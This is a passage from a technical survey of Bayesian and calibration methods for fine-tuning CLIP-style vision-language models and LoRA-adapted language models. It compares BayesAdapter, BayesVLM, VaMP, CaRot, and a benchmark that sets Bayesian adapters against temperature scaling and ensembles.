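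The full method, Bayesian parameter-efficient fine-tuning (Bayesian-PEFT), also averages three evidential models. Each has its own random seed and a different penalty on evidence for wrong classes, to encourage the models to rely on different features. The paper likens this to Stein variational gradient descent, an inference method that pushes its samples apart. The resemblance is loose, because the push in that method depends on how close the samples are, while each model here trains independently.

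The table gives ECE in per cent on CIFAR-100:

| Method | 1 image per class | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Evidential layer | 49.9 | 62.0 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Evidential layer, adjusted base rate | 7.7 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Bayesian-PEFT | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.2 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Temperature scaling does about as well as the adjusted base rate, so most of the improvement comes from sharpening the predictions by a suitable amount. The ensemble improves calibration a little further and raises accuracy from 77.6% to 80.1% with five images per class.

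Pandey and colleagues also gave CIFAR-100 images to models tuned on CIFAR-10, to test unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. Vacuity separated the two datasets better as the number of training images grew. With one image per class, some unfamiliar images had low vacuity, but disagreement among the models in the ensemble could still flag them. For one such image, the three models' vacuities were 0.38, 0.81 and 0.59.

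### Prompt tuning and words outside the task

CLIP's text encoder gives it a starting point for every class, including classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Prompt tuning uses this starting point by leaving both encoders unchanged and learning the words around the class name. CoOp, a standard version, replaces "a photo of a" with a few learnable vectors and trains them with the usual cross-entropy loss. The same vectors can then be used with any class name.

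Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, divided the classes of 11 image datasets in half. They trained on 16 images from each class in one half and tested on both halves. They compared CoOp with KgCoOp, which adds a penalty for moving the trained classes' text vectors away from those of the handwritten prompt. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, including results for the regulariser that they propose:

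| Method | Accuracy, trained classes (%) | Accuracy, new classes (%) | ECE, trained classes (%) | ECE, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.5 | 74.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| CoOp | 83.0 | 61.7 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
| KgCoOp | 82.3 | 72.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| CoOp with outlier regulariser | 83.2 | 72.0 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

CoOp is well calibrated on the trained classes but overconfident on the new ones. KgCoOp stays calibrated on the new classes but is underconfident on the trained ones.

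Wang, Li and Wei trace both results to the distances between text vectors. Cross-entropy loss favors a large gap between the correct class and the others, and since the image vectors are fixed, training pushes the text vectors apart. The new classes share the learned prompt, so their vectors spread out too. On a dataset of textures, CoOp widened the gap between the top logit and the rest for both the trained and the new classes. KgCoOp prevents this spread and keeps confidence near its zero-shot level, which is too low once accuracy on the trained classes has improved.

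The averages across the 11 datasets suggest another cause of the overconfidence. CoOp lowered accuracy on new classes by almost 13 points, although the paper describes accuracy as nearly unchanged. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so average confidence on new classes was at most 76.3% for CoOp and between 69.7% and 78.9% for zero-shot CLIP. CoOp may therefore have become overconfident mainly by making more mistakes.

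Their remedy, dynamic outlier regularisation, uses words outside the task much as an uncertainty-aware prior uses context points. It takes nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database with over 150,000 words, removes the trained classes and keeps the nouns most similar to them. Each training step draws a random batch of $B$ nouns and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left[1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(\psi(t'_b), \psi(t_b)\bigr)\right],$$

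where $t'_b$ is the learned prompt with noun $b$ and $t_b$ is the handwritten prompt with the same noun. The nouns need no images or labels. The penalty leaves the trained classes free to move, so it avoids much of KgCoOp's underconfidence.

The penalty encourages the model to treat these words as the pretrained model did, not to make uncertain predictions on them. This helps only because zero-shot CLIP was already well calibrated. The penalty resembles L2-SP, but it measures closeness in the text encoder's outputs instead of its weights. Since it is never negative, it could also serve as the cost function in a prior of the kind Rudner and colleagues define, although Wang, Li and Wei present it simply as a regulariser.

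The choice of words mattered little. In a separate comparison, ECE on new classes fell from 14.6% to 7.1% with similar nouns, 7.3% with random nouns and 7.7% with the least similar nouns. Using the names of the new classes, which would not normally be available, gave 4.3%. The choice probably matters little because every word shares the same few learned vectors, so keeping the prompt's behaviour stable on almost any words also limits how much it can change on others. A network with millions of free parameters has many more ways to satisfy a penalty on its context points while still changing elsewhere.

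The regulariser did not remove the trade-off entirely. With CoOp, ECE on new classes was still about two points higher than zero-shot CLIP's. With CoCoOp, a version of CoOp whose prompt depends on the image, the regulariser lowered ECE from 6.1% to 4.0% on new classes but raised it from 3.6% to 4.2% on trained ones.

The method also improved calibration under covariate shift. For CoOp trained on ImageNet, it reduced average ECE on four shifted versions of the dataset from 7.2% to 4.9%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 4.8%. Wang, Li and Wei extended the idea to methods that tune the image side, using ImageNet photographs as the outliers, and suggested generating images when suitable ones are hard to find.

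### A posterior over the classifier's weights

Another way to adapt CLIP is to compute the image vectors once and train a linear classifier on them. The text vectors provide its starting weights. CLAP, an existing method of this kind, minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n, W) + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\lambda_c\lVert w_c - t_c\rVert_2^2,$$

where $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$ and $t_c$ now stands for the text vector of that class.

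Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues point out in *BayesAdapter: enhanced uncertainty estimation in CLIP few-shot adaptation* that this is a MAP estimate. Their method shares only its name and the use of variational inference with Deng and Zhu's BayesAdapter. The prior for each class is a Gaussian centred on $t_c$, with variance $1/(2\lambda_c)$. The paper gives the variance as $2/\lambda_c$, but this error does not affect the experiments, which set the prior's width directly.

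L2-SP has to centre the prior for a new classification head on zero, but CLIP's text encoder provides a meaningful centre for each class's weights, along with their scale.

BayesAdapter keeps the prior's centre and replaces the MAP estimate with a Gaussian posterior. It uses variational inference to learn a mean for every weight and one variance $\sigma_c^2$ for each class. It predicts by averaging the softmax over samples from this posterior. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues set the prior's standard deviation to 0.01 for every class and dataset, without tuning anything on validation data.

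They tested it on 11 datasets with between 1 and 32 images per class. Besides ECE, they measured coverage at 99% confidence, which is the share of test images with confidence of at least 99%, provided that the model classifies at least 99% of those images correctly. The table shows averages for CLIP with a 50-layer ResNet and with a vision transformer (ViT):

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet (%) | ECE, ResNet (%) | Coverage, ResNet (%) | Accuracy, ViT (%) | ECE, ViT (%) | Coverage, ViT (%) |
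|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossModal | 69.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| TaskRes | 69.8 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 76.9 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| LP++ | 69.8 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| CLAP | 70.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 77.0 | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| BayesAdapter | 69.5 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 76.4 | 3.8 | 21.9 |

BayesAdapter has the lowest ECE, though CrossModal almost equals it with the vision transformer. BayesAdapter's advantage in coverage is larger. It is slightly less accurate than CLAP on average, but the most accurate of these methods with 32 images per class.

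All four competitors in the table were underconfident, but three older adapters in the same study were overconfident. CLAP's calibration got worse with more training images, probably because its penalty, like KgCoOp's, kept confidence close to the zero-shot level while accuracy rose.

Averaging over the posterior probably does not explain BayesAdapter's improvement over CLAP. Averaging over noisy logits usually lowers confidence, yet BayesAdapter is more confident than CLAP. The means of its weights must therefore have moved to positions that give the top class a larger lead in the logits. BayesAdapter also uses a different prior width, which can affect accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, accuracy fell to 58.7% because the weights could hardly move away from the text vectors. A MAP estimate with the same prior width of 0.01 would show how much averaging over the posterior contributes.

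The posterior also adds the same amount of noise to a class's logit for every image, familiar or not, because all the weights for a class have the same variance and CLIP scales every image vector to length 1. With $\tau = 100$ and a weight standard deviation of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 whether the image shows a known bird or a car. Laplace-LoRA, by contrast, gives larger variance to directions that the training data leave undetermined.

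### Priors that depend on the class

*VaMP* (Cheng and Han, NeurIPS 2025) puts the distribution over prompts instead of classifier weights. For each image $x$, small networks take CLIP's image vector and output the mean and variance of a Gaussian $q(z \mid x)$ over the learnable vectors $z$ in several layers of the text encoder. To classify the image, VaMP draws ten prompts from this Gaussian and averages the predictions.

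Training maximises an ELBO. In an ordinary version, the prior on $z$ would be a standard Gaussian for every class. VaMP instead averages the image vectors of the training examples in class $y$ to form a prototype $o_y$, from which another set of networks produces the prior's mean and variance. The divergence term becomes

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid o_y)\bigr),$$

which pulls the prompts for images of the same class towards each other.

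This prior differs from the others in how it can affect uncertainty. It cannot be fixed in advance because it depends on the label and on networks trained on the fine-tuning data. During training it steers the model toward prompts that suit each known class, but it does not constrain images from unknown classes. At test time, predictions use only $q(z \mid x)$, whose variance for an unfamiliar image is whatever the trained networks output.

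Cheng and Han evaluated VaMP mainly by accuracy, again training on half the classes of 11 datasets with 16 images each. They built up the method in stages from MMRL, an existing way of tuning prompts for both text and images:

| Version | Accuracy, trained classes (%) | Accuracy, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMRL, the same prompts for every image | 85.7 | 77.2 |
| Prompts that depend on the image | 85.9 | 78.1 |
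| Distribution over prompts, standard Gaussian prior | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| Distribution over prompts, class-dependent prior | 86.5 | 78.7 |

Most of the gain on new classes came from letting the prompt depend on the image, which requires no Bayesian inference. The class-dependent prior added 0.2 points on new classes and 0.3 on trained classes. With a different starting method, MaPLe, the prior added 0.8 points on new classes and 0.4 on trained classes. Tests of calibration or detection would be needed to determine whether the variances are a useful measure of uncertainty, since accuracy does not measure this.

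### Carrying uncertainty into the similarity

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds uncertainty to a finished CLIP model without further training. Its method, BayesVLM, applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer of each encoder, a matrix that projects the encoder's features into the space where CLIP compares images with text. The prior is the zero-mean Gaussian implied by weight decay in pretraining, and the data are 327,000 image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public pretraining collection.

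CLIP's training loss complicates this, because it compares each image with all the captions in a batch and so does not treat the pairs as independent. Baumann and colleagues split the loss into its image-to-text and text-to-image halves and approximate the posterior of each projection matrix separately, holding the other encoder's vectors fixed. Their measurements suggest that treating the matrices separately ignores low to moderate dependence between them.

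Let $P$ be the image projection and $f$ the features it receives. If $P$ is Gaussian, then the image vector $g = Pf$ is Gaussian too, with covariance

$$\bigl(f^\top \tilde A^{-1} f\bigr)\,\tilde B^{-1}.$$

$\tilde A$ measures how strongly the features of the sampled pretraining images point in each direction, and $\tilde B$ plays a similar role for the output. The number in parentheses is larger when $f$ points in a direction that was rare in pretraining. This uncertainty therefore depends on how similar the image is to those seen in pretraining, unlike BayesAdapter's noise.

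Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, so its distribution is not Gaussian. BayesVLM approximates it by a Gaussian anyway. With $h$ for the text vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for the means and variances of the components, the approximate mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g, h)] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{h,i}^2 + \sigma_{h,i}^2)}}.$$

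A similar formula gives the variance. Uncertainty increases the denominator, which shrinks every similarity. The method then divides each logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the logit's variance. This standard approximation accounts for the variance, so the method needs no sampling.

In the robin example, the similarities were 0.30 and 0.28 and the confidence was 0.88. Suppose the image vector has a mean of length 1 and 512 components with equal variances that sum to 0.1, and the text vectors have no uncertainty. The lead falls from 2 to 1.91 because the similarities shrink, then to 1.46 after the correction for variance, which gives a confidence of 0.81. If the variances sum to 0.4, the confidence is 0.72. In this simple case, BayesVLM amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

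Baumann and colleagues compared BayesVLM with ordinary temperature scaling in zero-shot classification. Each method has a number tuned on ImageNet validation images. In BayesVLM, this number is a count that compensates for using only a small sample of the pretraining data.

| Test set | ECE, CLIP (%) | ECE, temperature scaling (%) | ECE, BayesVLM (%) | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
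| Flowers-102 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Food-101 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| UCF101 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| SUN397 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

BayesVLM matched or beat temperature scaling's ECE on every dataset tested. Temperature scaling slightly worsened ECE on Food-101 and CIFAR-10, but BayesVLM did not. NLL was almost the same for both methods. BayesVLM thus matches confidence to accuracy more closely on new tasks, but its probabilities are no more informative overall.

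The method added less than 5% to CLIP's running time. It also worked when Baumann and colleagues estimated the posterior from a different public collection, as a user would have to do for a model with undisclosed training data. ECE changed by at most 0.7 points on six of the seven test sets and rose from 2.1% to 3.9% on SUN397.

The uncertainty can also help identify the most informative labelled examples for fine-tuning. Baumann and colleagues used it to choose examples from a mixture of art, clip art, product photographs and other image types, then fine-tuned the image projection on those examples. The resulting models were more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen examples. Choosing by entropy among examples close to the test images sometimes gave similar accuracy but a higher NLL.

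### Calibration without a posterior

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces CaRot, a method meant to keep CLIP accurate and calibrated under covariate shift. CaRot uses neither a prior nor a posterior. The paper derives one upper bound for both the classification error and the calibration error on shifted data. Besides a remainder that CaRot does not target, the bound consists of the calibration error on in-distribution data and a term that shrinks as the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the in-distribution inputs grows.

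A small example shows why that singular value matters. Suppose the training images have features $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The feature covariance matrix has singular values 2 and 0, because the two features are always equal. Classifier weights of $(2, 2)$ and $(10, -6)$ give the same logits on these images. But on a shifted image with features $(1, -1)$, the first classifier has a logit of 0 and the second a logit of 16. If the features varied independently in training, the data would distinguish the two classifiers.

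CaRot's loss has a component for each part of the bound. The method fine-tunes CLIP with the image-text loss from pretraining and adds a penalty that pushes the columns of the image projection to be perpendicular and have length 1, which discourages redundant features. It also keeps the model's predictions close to those made with a running average of its earlier weights. These softer targets limit overconfidence, much like the early checkpoint in Xie and colleagues' method. Oh and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on ImageNet with CaRot are more accurate and better calibrated on shifted versions of ImageNet than those fine-tuned with earlier methods.

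The bound covers images whose correct class is among the available answers. It does not guarantee that the model will flag an image from an unknown class.

### Which part of the inference each method changes

VaMP is the only one of these methods that introduces a new prior, and it also changes the posterior. BayesAdapter takes its prior, except for the width, from CLAP and changes how the model represents the posterior. BayesVLM changes only the posterior, since its prior is the weight decay that CLIP's developers already used.

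CaRot and the outlier regulariser change neither the prior nor the posterior, although the regulariser's penalty could be written as a prior on the prompt. Bayesian-PEFT belongs in the same group despite its name, because its base rate rescales finished predictions and its three-model ensemble is at most a rough substitute for a posterior.

These priors centre the weights on text vectors or on zero, or tie prompts to known classes. None is uncertainty-aware, because none gives higher density to models that are uncertain about unfamiliar images.

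## Comparison with temperature scaling and ensembles

The teams that proposed the Bayesian adapters also ran most of the tests, each with its own language model, settings and baselines. When Samplawski and colleagues introduced ScalaBL, they compared it with weight decay, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, but not with temperature scaling, which adds a single parameter to an ordinary adapter. To find out whether Bayesian fine-tuning is worth the extra computation, someone has to train all the methods, including simple ones like temperature scaling, on the same models and data.

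*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark that Samplawski and colleagues released in June 2026, makes this kind of comparison on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion. It tests ordinary LoRA with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method that adds noise to a finished adapter. In the main experiments, the adapters have rank 8 and mostly train for 5,000 steps. Methods that draw samples average ten samples for each prediction, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

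Four of the five people who built the benchmark also created ScalaBL, so they have an interest in how it performs. The code is public, and they copied each method's settings from its original implementation instead of retuning them, which leaves less room to favour one method. However, settings chosen for a model with seven billion parameters may not suit one with 0.6 billion.

### Headroom

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual test sets can hardly distinguish the methods, because fine-tuning teaches the model so little. They call the gap between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model the dataset's headroom. The table shows it for the eight-billion-parameter models with ordinary LoRA:

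| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small | 51.1 | 76.0 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7 | 84.2 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SLAKE | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 67.3 | 96.6 | 1.918 | 0.092 |
| MathVerse | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

The task in Circuit Logic is to find the output of a Boolean circuit drawn in text characters. SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about radiology images. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the task is to identify which of four equations produced the curve shown.

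On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 0.6 points, although the paper's appendix shows no gain, with 91.2% both before and after. A Bayesian adapter trained on such a dataset mostly recalibrates answers the model could already give, which temperature scaling can do with one parameter. On Winogrande, the model starts near chance and gains 25 points, but its NLL worsens to 2.614. Assigning 50% to each answer would give an NLL of 0.69, so the fine-tuned model's high NLL reflects confident mistakes. MathVerse also has little headroom, but there the reason is that the model does poorly both before and after training.

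In a later test on Circuit Logic, several methods scored exactly 61.3% with all four seeds, which is probably the score for always giving the more common answer. Always giving the other answer would score 38.7%, the same as the pretrained model. Fine-tuning therefore gains about 45 points over the pretrained model, but only about 23 over the better constant guess.

### Results on familiar data

With the eight-billion-parameter models, temperature scaling matched or came close to the best Bayesian methods on most datasets:

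| Method | OpenBookQA ECE (%) | OpenBookQA NLL | SLAKE ECE (%) | SLAKE NLL | MathVerse ECE (%) | MathVerse NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.6 | 0.350 | 10.0 | 0.980 | 43.9 | 4.757 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3 | 0.221 | 3.2 | 0.270 | 9.7 | 1.136 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.7 | 0.285 | 8.2 | 0.716 | 22.2 | 1.849 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 | 0.245 | 10.9 | 0.320 | 6.9 | 1.107 |
| BLoB | 3.3 | 0.217 | 4.9 | 0.276 | 17.1 | 1.218 |
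| ScalaBL | 2.6 | 0.210 | 3.7 | 0.265 | 15.3 | 1.072 |
| Added noise | 4.1 | 0.268 | 8.1 | 0.582 | 36.4 | 3.180 |

Little room for improvement can explain this result on OpenBookQA, where every method's accuracy was between 91.9% and 92.5%, but not on SLAKE, where fine-tuning raised accuracy by ten points and temperature scaling still had the lowest ECE.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong answer. On MathVerse, ScalaBL answered 58.4% of questions correctly, the ensemble 57.1% and BLoB 56.9%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary LoRA. The test set has only 315 questions, so each figure has a standard error of almost three points, but all three methods scored higher than LoRA.

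Temperature scaling also had an advantage over the other methods because it used labelled validation examples that they did not train on. SLAKE has 355 such examples, and adding them to its 1,681 training examples would have enlarged the training set by about a fifth.

Adding noise to an ordinary adapter helped much less here than adding it to BLoB's means did in the original tests. The search for the noise scale used the training set and allowed the NLL to rise by 0.3%. An adapter that has nearly memorised its training set has an NLL close to zero there, so a 0.3% rise allows very little noise. A held-out anchor set might have worked better.

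Larger models needed less correction. As model size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 20.9% to 4.6% with ordinary LoRA, from 5.6% to 3.1% with temperature scaling, and from 5.2% to 2.5% with BLoB.

The smallest model's results also show that a method can have a low ECE without having learned anything. On the small Winogrande set, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6% with this model, against 40.1% for ordinary LoRA. But BLoB's accuracy was 50.1%, against 57.4% for ordinary LoRA, and its NLL was 0.694, so it was in effect giving each of the two answers a probability of about 50% on every question.

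### More training data

Winogrande comes in nested training sets, which makes it possible to vary the amount of data while keeping the task and the test questions fixed. With the eight-billion-parameter model, NLL changed as follows:

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
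| Ensemble of ten | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |

With 10,234 examples, the choice of method hardly matters, and ordinary LoRA has a lower NLL than ScalaBL. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce.

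Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL at the two smallest training set sizes, but its temperature is fitted on an unrealistically large validation split. Winogrande has no official validation split, so the benchmark takes one from the questions that appear only in the largest training set. That split has 30,164 labelled questions, 188 times as many as the smallest training set, and in practice anyone with that many labels would train on most of them.

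Temperature scaling left an ECE of 12.6% with 640 training examples and 10.3% with 2,558. With so much validation data, sampling error in the temperature can't be the reason. The validation questions may be easier than the test questions, which would make the fitted temperature too low for the test set. BLoB and ScalaBL, which did not use the validation data, had ECEs of 6.6% and 4.1% with 2,558 examples. This is the clearest advantage of Bayesian training on familiar data, and it appears at a moderate training-set size rather than the smallest.

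### Shifted inputs

The benchmark repeats the earlier test of training on OpenBookQA and answering questions from MMLU, but uses a corrected version of MMLU. Averaged over biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics, the eight-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 21.8% with ordinary LoRA and 19.2% with the ensemble. BLoB reduced it to 14.9%, ScalaBL to 14.1%, temperature scaling to 12.6% and Laplace-LoRA to 11.4%. A temperature fitted on elementary science questions therefore worked better on these subjects than BLoB and ScalaBL, two of the leading Bayesian methods, although the gaps among the last four methods are small given that each subject has about 100 questions.

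A fitted temperature can also worsen calibration. In another test, Samplawski and colleagues trained the models on Boolean formulas and tested them on the equivalent circuit drawings. With the four-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling slightly lowered NLL on formulas, from 0.288 to 0.286, but on drawings it raised NLL from 0.773 to 0.848 and ECE from 26.6% to 29.3%. The model was probably a little underconfident on formulas, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and sharpened every prediction, including the overconfident ones on drawings. BLoB and ScalaBL had NLLs of about 0.67 on drawings, which is better but still close to the 0.69 of a uniform guess.

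For the noisy-image test, Samplawski and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the SLAKE test images, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a 0–255 brightness scale, and ran the evaluation ten times for each of the four training seeds. Accuracy and NLL got worse for every method. At the highest noise level, they measured predictive entropy on the images each model misclassified. It stayed low for ordinary LoRA, with and without weight decay, and was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the added-noise method. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

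High entropy on misclassified images is desirable, but a method can achieve it by lowering confidence on all images, as a temperature above 1 does. Showing that a method detects noise also requires its entropy on correctly classified images, or an AUROC for separating errors from correct answers.

### Choosing what to label

Bayesian methods did better in active learning, where their uncertainty determined which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA with the eight-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained an adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on ten labelled questions, then scored 1,000 unlabelled questions drawn at random from the pool. They obtained labels for the ten with the highest scores, added them to the training set and repeated the cycle.

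For ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling, the score is predictive entropy. For methods that produce several predictions per question, it is

$$H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Bigr) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s),$$

the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions $p_s$. This score, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the draws. A label is more useful for a question on which the draws confidently disagree, because it tells the model which draw was right, whereas a question on which they all predict 50:50 may simply be ambiguous.

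All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than ordinary LoRA. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and the added-noise method. BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because there were too few examples to estimate the Fisher information well.

They attribute ScalaBL's success to regularisation from having so few random dimensions. This fits the results on the full training set of 10,000 examples, where ScalaBL had the highest NLL of any method on this task, 0.141 against 0.092 for ordinary LoRA. Whatever restrains ScalaBL therefore helps with tens of examples but hurts with thousands.

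The experiment changes the training method and the selection rule together, so the source of the advantage is hard to identify. It may come from better selection, but a method that resists overfitting would also have a lower NLL when trained on a small set of random examples. Training every method on the same sequence of examples would separate the two effects.

Temperature scaling has a more basic problem in this setting, because it needs its own labels. A validation set of 100 questions would use as many labels as ten rounds of labelling provide. When labels are that scarce, a method that needs no validation data has a practical advantage.

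### Ensembles of adapters

Ensembling, the other obvious alternative to a Bayesian adapter, helped surprisingly little in the benchmark. On SLAKE and small Winogrande sets, ten adapters trained from different seeds were only somewhat better calibrated than one. Small ensembles have done better in other tests, such as those in ScalaBL with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Some of the benchmark's results suggest a problem with how its ensembles were trained. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can't have a higher NLL than the average of its members' NLLs. If two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their NLLs average 0.40, while the averaged probability of 0.7 has an NLL of 0.36. Yet on SymbolicRegressionQA the ensemble had an NLL of 0.132, compared with 0.092 for adapters trained singly, so its members must have been worse on average than the single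 adapters. Samplawski and colleagues trained the ten members in parallel, and something in that procedure may have trained each of them less well. The benchmark probably understates how well ensembles can perform, at least on this task.

Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, looked more closely at how ensembles behave during fine-tuning. They trained adapters for Mistral-7B, an open language model, on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. They also interpret the ensemble as an approximate posterior, made of one very narrow Gaussian around each member. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, which adds the penalty

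$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert B^{(i)}A^{(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the adapted weight matrices. Because the penalty applies to the product $BA$, rescaling the two matrices against each other doesn't change it.

Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 adapters had almost the same NLL, so most of the benefit came from the first five. All three overfitted less than a single adapter. NLL was lowest after three passes over the data. By the sixth pass it had risen because the adapters had become more confident in their wrong answers, though accuracy had hardly dropped.

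At that stage, however, the members usually disagreed about the questions the ensemble got wrong, and they mostly agreed and were almost certain about the ones it got right. Balabanov and Linander suggest using disagreement, measured by the same formula as BALD, to filter out unreliable answers, even from an ensemble that has trained past its best NLL.

The filter would work less well on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Many of the ensemble's wrong answers there had high entropy but low disagreement, because all the members gave similarly uncertain predictions. Disagreement would therefore miss errors that predictive entropy would catch. Balabanov and Linander show the distributions of both scores but do not turn them into a selective-prediction score. Their main experiments compare ensembles of different sizes, not ensembles with temperature scaling.

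### Costs

The methods differ more in the cost of making predictions than in the cost of training. A typical training run in the benchmark takes between 5 and 20 minutes, depending on the method, model and dataset. The costs for the benchmark's settings are as follows:

| Method | Training | Computation per prediction | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | One run | One pass | None |
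| Temperature scaling | One run | One pass | Labelled validation data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | Ten passes | None |
| Ensemble | Ten runs | Ten passes | Storage for ten adapters |
| BLoB, ScalaBL | One run | Ten passes | Variances learned in training |
| Added noise | One run and a short search | Ten passes | Anchor examples |
| Laplace-LoRA | One run and a Fisher estimate | One pass plus gradients | Much more memory |

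All the sampling methods were much slower than ordinary LoRA because each of the ten passes goes through the whole model. None was significantly faster than the others, and ScalaBL's very small number of extra parameters does not shorten the passes. The passes run one after another, which keeps peak memory at the level of a single adapter.

Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes, but it has to compute gradients for every test input. It was slower than ordinary LoRA, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method.

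Samplawski and colleagues write that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier will probably find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature than to use their own method.

### What one temperature cannot change

Calibration is only part of what a user may want from uncertainty. In selective prediction, the model declines its least confident cases, so the order of the cases matters more than the size of the numbers. In a two-class task, temperature scaling can't change that order. If the top logit leads the other by $\ell$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

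$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell/T}},$$

which increases with $\ell$ for every positive $T$. Three cases with leads of 0.5, 2 and 4 have confidences of 0.62, 0.88 and 0.98 at $T = 1$, and 0.56, 0.73 and 0.88 at $T = 2$. The same case is the first to go. Entropy gives the same order as confidence when there are two classes, so it makes no difference which of them the user chooses.

On Winogrande and SLAKE, therefore, a temperature-scaled adapter has the same selective-prediction curve as the original adapter, however much its ECE improves. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is also unchanged. Temperature changes how many cases are answered if the user sets a confidence threshold in advance, such as 90%, but it has no effect if the rule is to answer a fixed share of cases, such as the most confident 80%.

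With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence, though the temperature is not fitted to improve that ranking. Suppose that in one four-option question the top answer's logit is 1 above one rival's and 10 above the other two, and in another question it is 2.2 above all three. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.50, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

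Averaging over posterior draws can reorder cases by confidence even with two classes, because the logits vary more for some inputs than for others. Suppose one case has a logit lead of 3 with a variance of 8 across draws, and another has a lead of 2 with no variance. A single model gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.88. Averaging with the approximation BayesVLM uses lowers the first to about 0.81 and leaves the second at 0.88. The reordering improves selective prediction if high variance tends to accompany errors, and harms it otherwise.

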